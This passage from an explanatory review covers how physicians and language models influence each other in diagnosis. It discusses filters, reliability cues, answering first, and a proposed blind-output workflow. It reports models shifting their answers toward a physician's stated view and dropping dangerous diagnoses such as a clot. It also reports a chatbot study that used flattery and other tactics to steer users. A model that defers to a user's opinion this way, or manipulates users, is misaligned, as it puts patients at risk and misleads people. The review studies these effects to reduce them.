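| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The last row is based on only 27 steps, so 3.7% is an average of one step per model. GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 at least once before the change and between 10 and 14 afterwards, depending on the version. These numbers are too small to show that stating uncertainty prevents the most dangerous repetitions.

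Lopez and colleagues did not test these statements in the experiment where the clinician argues with the model. A model told that a physician is unsure or inexperienced might also reject her valid corrections.

#### Keeping only what recurs

A hospital can also run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half the runs. Across all 21 model variants, Lopez and colleagues found that this filter cut the share of potentially fatal steps the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. It kept 73.1% of the helpful steps from the expert input and removed 20.5%, and the models had apparently never proposed the rest.

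The filter removed every potentially fatal step for ten variants. It failed with the models that copied most consistently, as GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of those steps after filtering and LLaMA-3.3-70B repeated 33.3%.

The fall from 32.1% to 5.3% probably overstates the benefit, because the first figure counts steps that appeared in any of 20 runs, and a physician normally reads only one. The filter kept steps that appeared in 11 to 20 runs and removed those that appeared in one to ten. The published shares therefore imply that a single answer contained between about 4% and 19% of the potentially fatal steps on average, so 5.3% could be a large improvement or none. By the same calculation, a single answer contained between 41% and 83% of the helpful steps, so the filter may have given the physician fewer of those or more.

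Filtering can also make steering worse when the physician's view shifts the model's answers consistently. In an earlier example, the model listed a clot in 80% of blind runs and 45% of exposed runs. If a hospital kept only diagnoses that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the clot would survive the filter almost every time without her view, but only about 25% of the time with it. The filter would increase the effect of her view from 35 percentage points to about 75. Lopez and colleagues filtered only next steps, but the same arithmetic applies to diagnoses. A hospital that uses such a filter should therefore apply it to blind output.

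#### Allowing more reasoning

More reasoning before the answer reduced the harm from misleading input in some models. Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 points to 3.9, and GPT-5 improved similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points at different settings, with no consistent trend.

Extra reasoning takes time and money and may make a model harder to correct, as it seems to have done with GPT-5. Lopez and colleagues expect that changes to model training would work better than any of these adjustments, but they did not test this.

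### Helping the expert judge the model's answer

None of those experiments measured what a physician did with the improved output. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for relying too much on AI into two main types. Some make people consider the evidence themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the AI is.

#### Recording a first answer

An expert who writes down her answer first has to consider the evidence without the AI. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged whether defendants were guilty. When the AI's assessment was wrong, those who judged before seeing it were more accurate than those who judged after it had been shown and removed from the screen. But the first group gave these answers before the AI could mislead them, so the comparison can't show whether answering first would have protected their final answers.

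Trials that varied who answered first have found no reliable difference in final accuracy. A newer study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about whether answering first keeps physicians independent. It used 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related disorders and an AI, PULSE, that combines a language model with a search of the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then reviewed PULSE's output and could revise their diagnoses. Another three specialists and three residents saw its output from the start.

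| | Answered first (5 physicians) | Saw the AI from the start (6 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–62.2% |
| Right when PULSE was wrong (35 cases) | 0–3 cases | 3–14 cases |
| Wrong when PULSE was right (47 cases) | 4–10 cases | 6–20 cases |

The case counts are calculated from the published percentages. Physicians who answered first ended up agreeing with PULSE more than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. They may have treated its output as a correction to finished work, while the others used it as one source among several. But the groups contained different people, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the difference may have nothing to do with the order.

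Experts can also become committed to their first answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched the psychologists' own judgments. An expert who judges advice by her first answer will reject more of the AI's errors when she is right, and more of its corrections when she is wrong. The physicians in Rosenbacke's study, for instance, kept most of their wrong answers when the algorithm correctly disagreed. But the specialists who reviewed PULSE's output seem to have accepted most of its corrections, so commitment doesn't always have this effect.

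Recording a first answer as a probability might make it easier to revise. A physician who has written "heart failure 70%, clot 20%" can raise the second figure without saying she was wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this with a language model. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned physicians to record or skip a first answer and then shown both groups the same model output.

#### Requiring alternatives

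Another approach is to require the expert to name an alternative to the AI's answer, or a reason it might be wrong, before she accepts it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which such requirements reduced reliance on wrong advice. Participants often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

The benefit may not carry over to conversations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 lay people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other tactics to steer their choices. They followed it 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared beside the manipulative message. A version of the warning that also required a written response had no detectable benefit, though with 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a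 modest one. The paper also cites a study of decisions about mental health emergencies in which similar requirements failed to counter biased AI.

A system could also supply the alternatives itself, like the early lists that helped the English family doctors.

#### Showing how reliable the advice is

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested reliability cues in a trial released in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. As in the group's earlier trial, physicians could ignore the advice.

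The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the rating would be the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

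Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The advice was the same whatever the physicians thought, so the trial measured only the AI-to-expert direction. The gain is an average over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three with errors, it was about 15 points in those.

The physicians may have read the advice more carefully, or they may just have followed the lights. Either would raise scores if the lights were usually right. A trial could test which happened by sometimes showing a red light next to sound advice. Physicians who just follow the light would reject that advice, while those who check the advice itself would usually accept it. The trial would also need a group that saw only the accuracy figure, because Qazi and colleagues always showed it together with the lights.

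Following a second machine could still reduce errors. If physicians notice eight of 20 wrong recommendations by themselves and the light turns red for 15, they will avoid more errors by following the light. But they may then accept the other five without checking them, including some they would otherwise have caught.

The lights would probably miss real errors more often than planted ones. One of the three rating models also gave the advice, so it could flag a mistake that researchers had inserted but might give a high confidence rating to one of its own. Other models might share that mistake, as the models at Mount Sinai often did.

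Some signs of reliability make physicians trust advice more without helping them tell good advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* compares advice that physicians judged to have a supporting citation with advice they judged to have none.

| | Without a supporting citation | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted when the physician was wrong | 34% | 77% |
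| Wrong advice accepted when the physician was right | 8% | 65% |
| Difference | 26 points | 12 points |

Physicians accepted correct advice much more often when it had a supporting citation, but their acceptance of wrong advice rose even more. The researchers did not assign this support at random, so physicians who already found the advice convincing may have judged its citation more generously.

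The wording of the advice matters too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. A biased AI's recommendations led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI used descriptive flags instead of recommending an action, the clinicians' decisions remained unbiased. Clinicians might also ignore useful flags, so a hospital that adopts them should check that they still change decisions when the AI is right.

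### A workflow that keeps a blind output and then allows discussion

A hospital can combine several of these remedies, letting the physician discuss a case with the model after it has answered independently:

1. The physician enters the facts of the case without her diagnosis. The system runs the model several times and stores the results without showing them to her.
2. She records her leading diagnosis, its probability, the most dangerous alternative and her next step.
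3. The system shows her the blind list beside her own answer and saves both so that nobody can edit them.
4. In a second conversation, she tells the model what she thinks, why, and how sure she is.
5. She makes her decision with the blind list still on screen, and gives a reason if she dismisses a dangerous diagnosis on it.

Suppose she records heart failure at 70% and plans no scan for the breathless patient, while the blind list includes a clot. In the discussion, she adds that the patient stopped taking her diuretic last week, which isn't in the chart. The model then drops the clot. Because the blind list was saved, she can see that the model changed its answer after her input, not just that it agrees with her.

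That change may be justified, because the missed diuretic is evidence for heart failure. The system can check by running the model again on the chart and the new fact, without her diagnosis. If the clot usually reappears on the list, her opinion probably removed it, but if it stays off, the new fact was probably enough.

| Part of the workflow | What researchers have tested | What they have not |
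|---|---|---|
| Blind output before discussion | Everett's AI-first physicians worked from blind lists | Whether keeping the list on screen protects them during a discussion |
| A recorded first answer | Everett's AI-second physicians and Huang's specialists gave one | Whether it helps when both groups see the same output |
| Stated uncertainty | Three models reading a clinician's list | A discussion with a real physician |
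| A rerun with only the new facts | Comparisons of models with and without a clinician's view | Whether physicians use the result well |

No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence. It could also fail at the discussion stage, since a model that shifts toward the physician's view may give her a persuasive reason to dismiss its earlier warning. A three-group trial could add this workflow as a fourth group and compare its results with those of physicians who saw only the blind output. If the discussion made decisions worse, the hospital could stop after the third step.

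The workflow takes longer than a single question, so it suits cases where the diagnosis is uncertain and there is time to think. It could also lead to too many tests. In the Veterans Affairs study, only about 1% of breathless heart failure patients had a clot diagnosed within 30 days. If the blind list named a clot for 800 of 1,000 such patients and each mention led to a scan, the hospital would do 800 scans to find at most about a dozen clots. The hospital should let physicians dismiss a listed diagnosis by giving a short reason, and count the extra scans as a drawback of the workflow.
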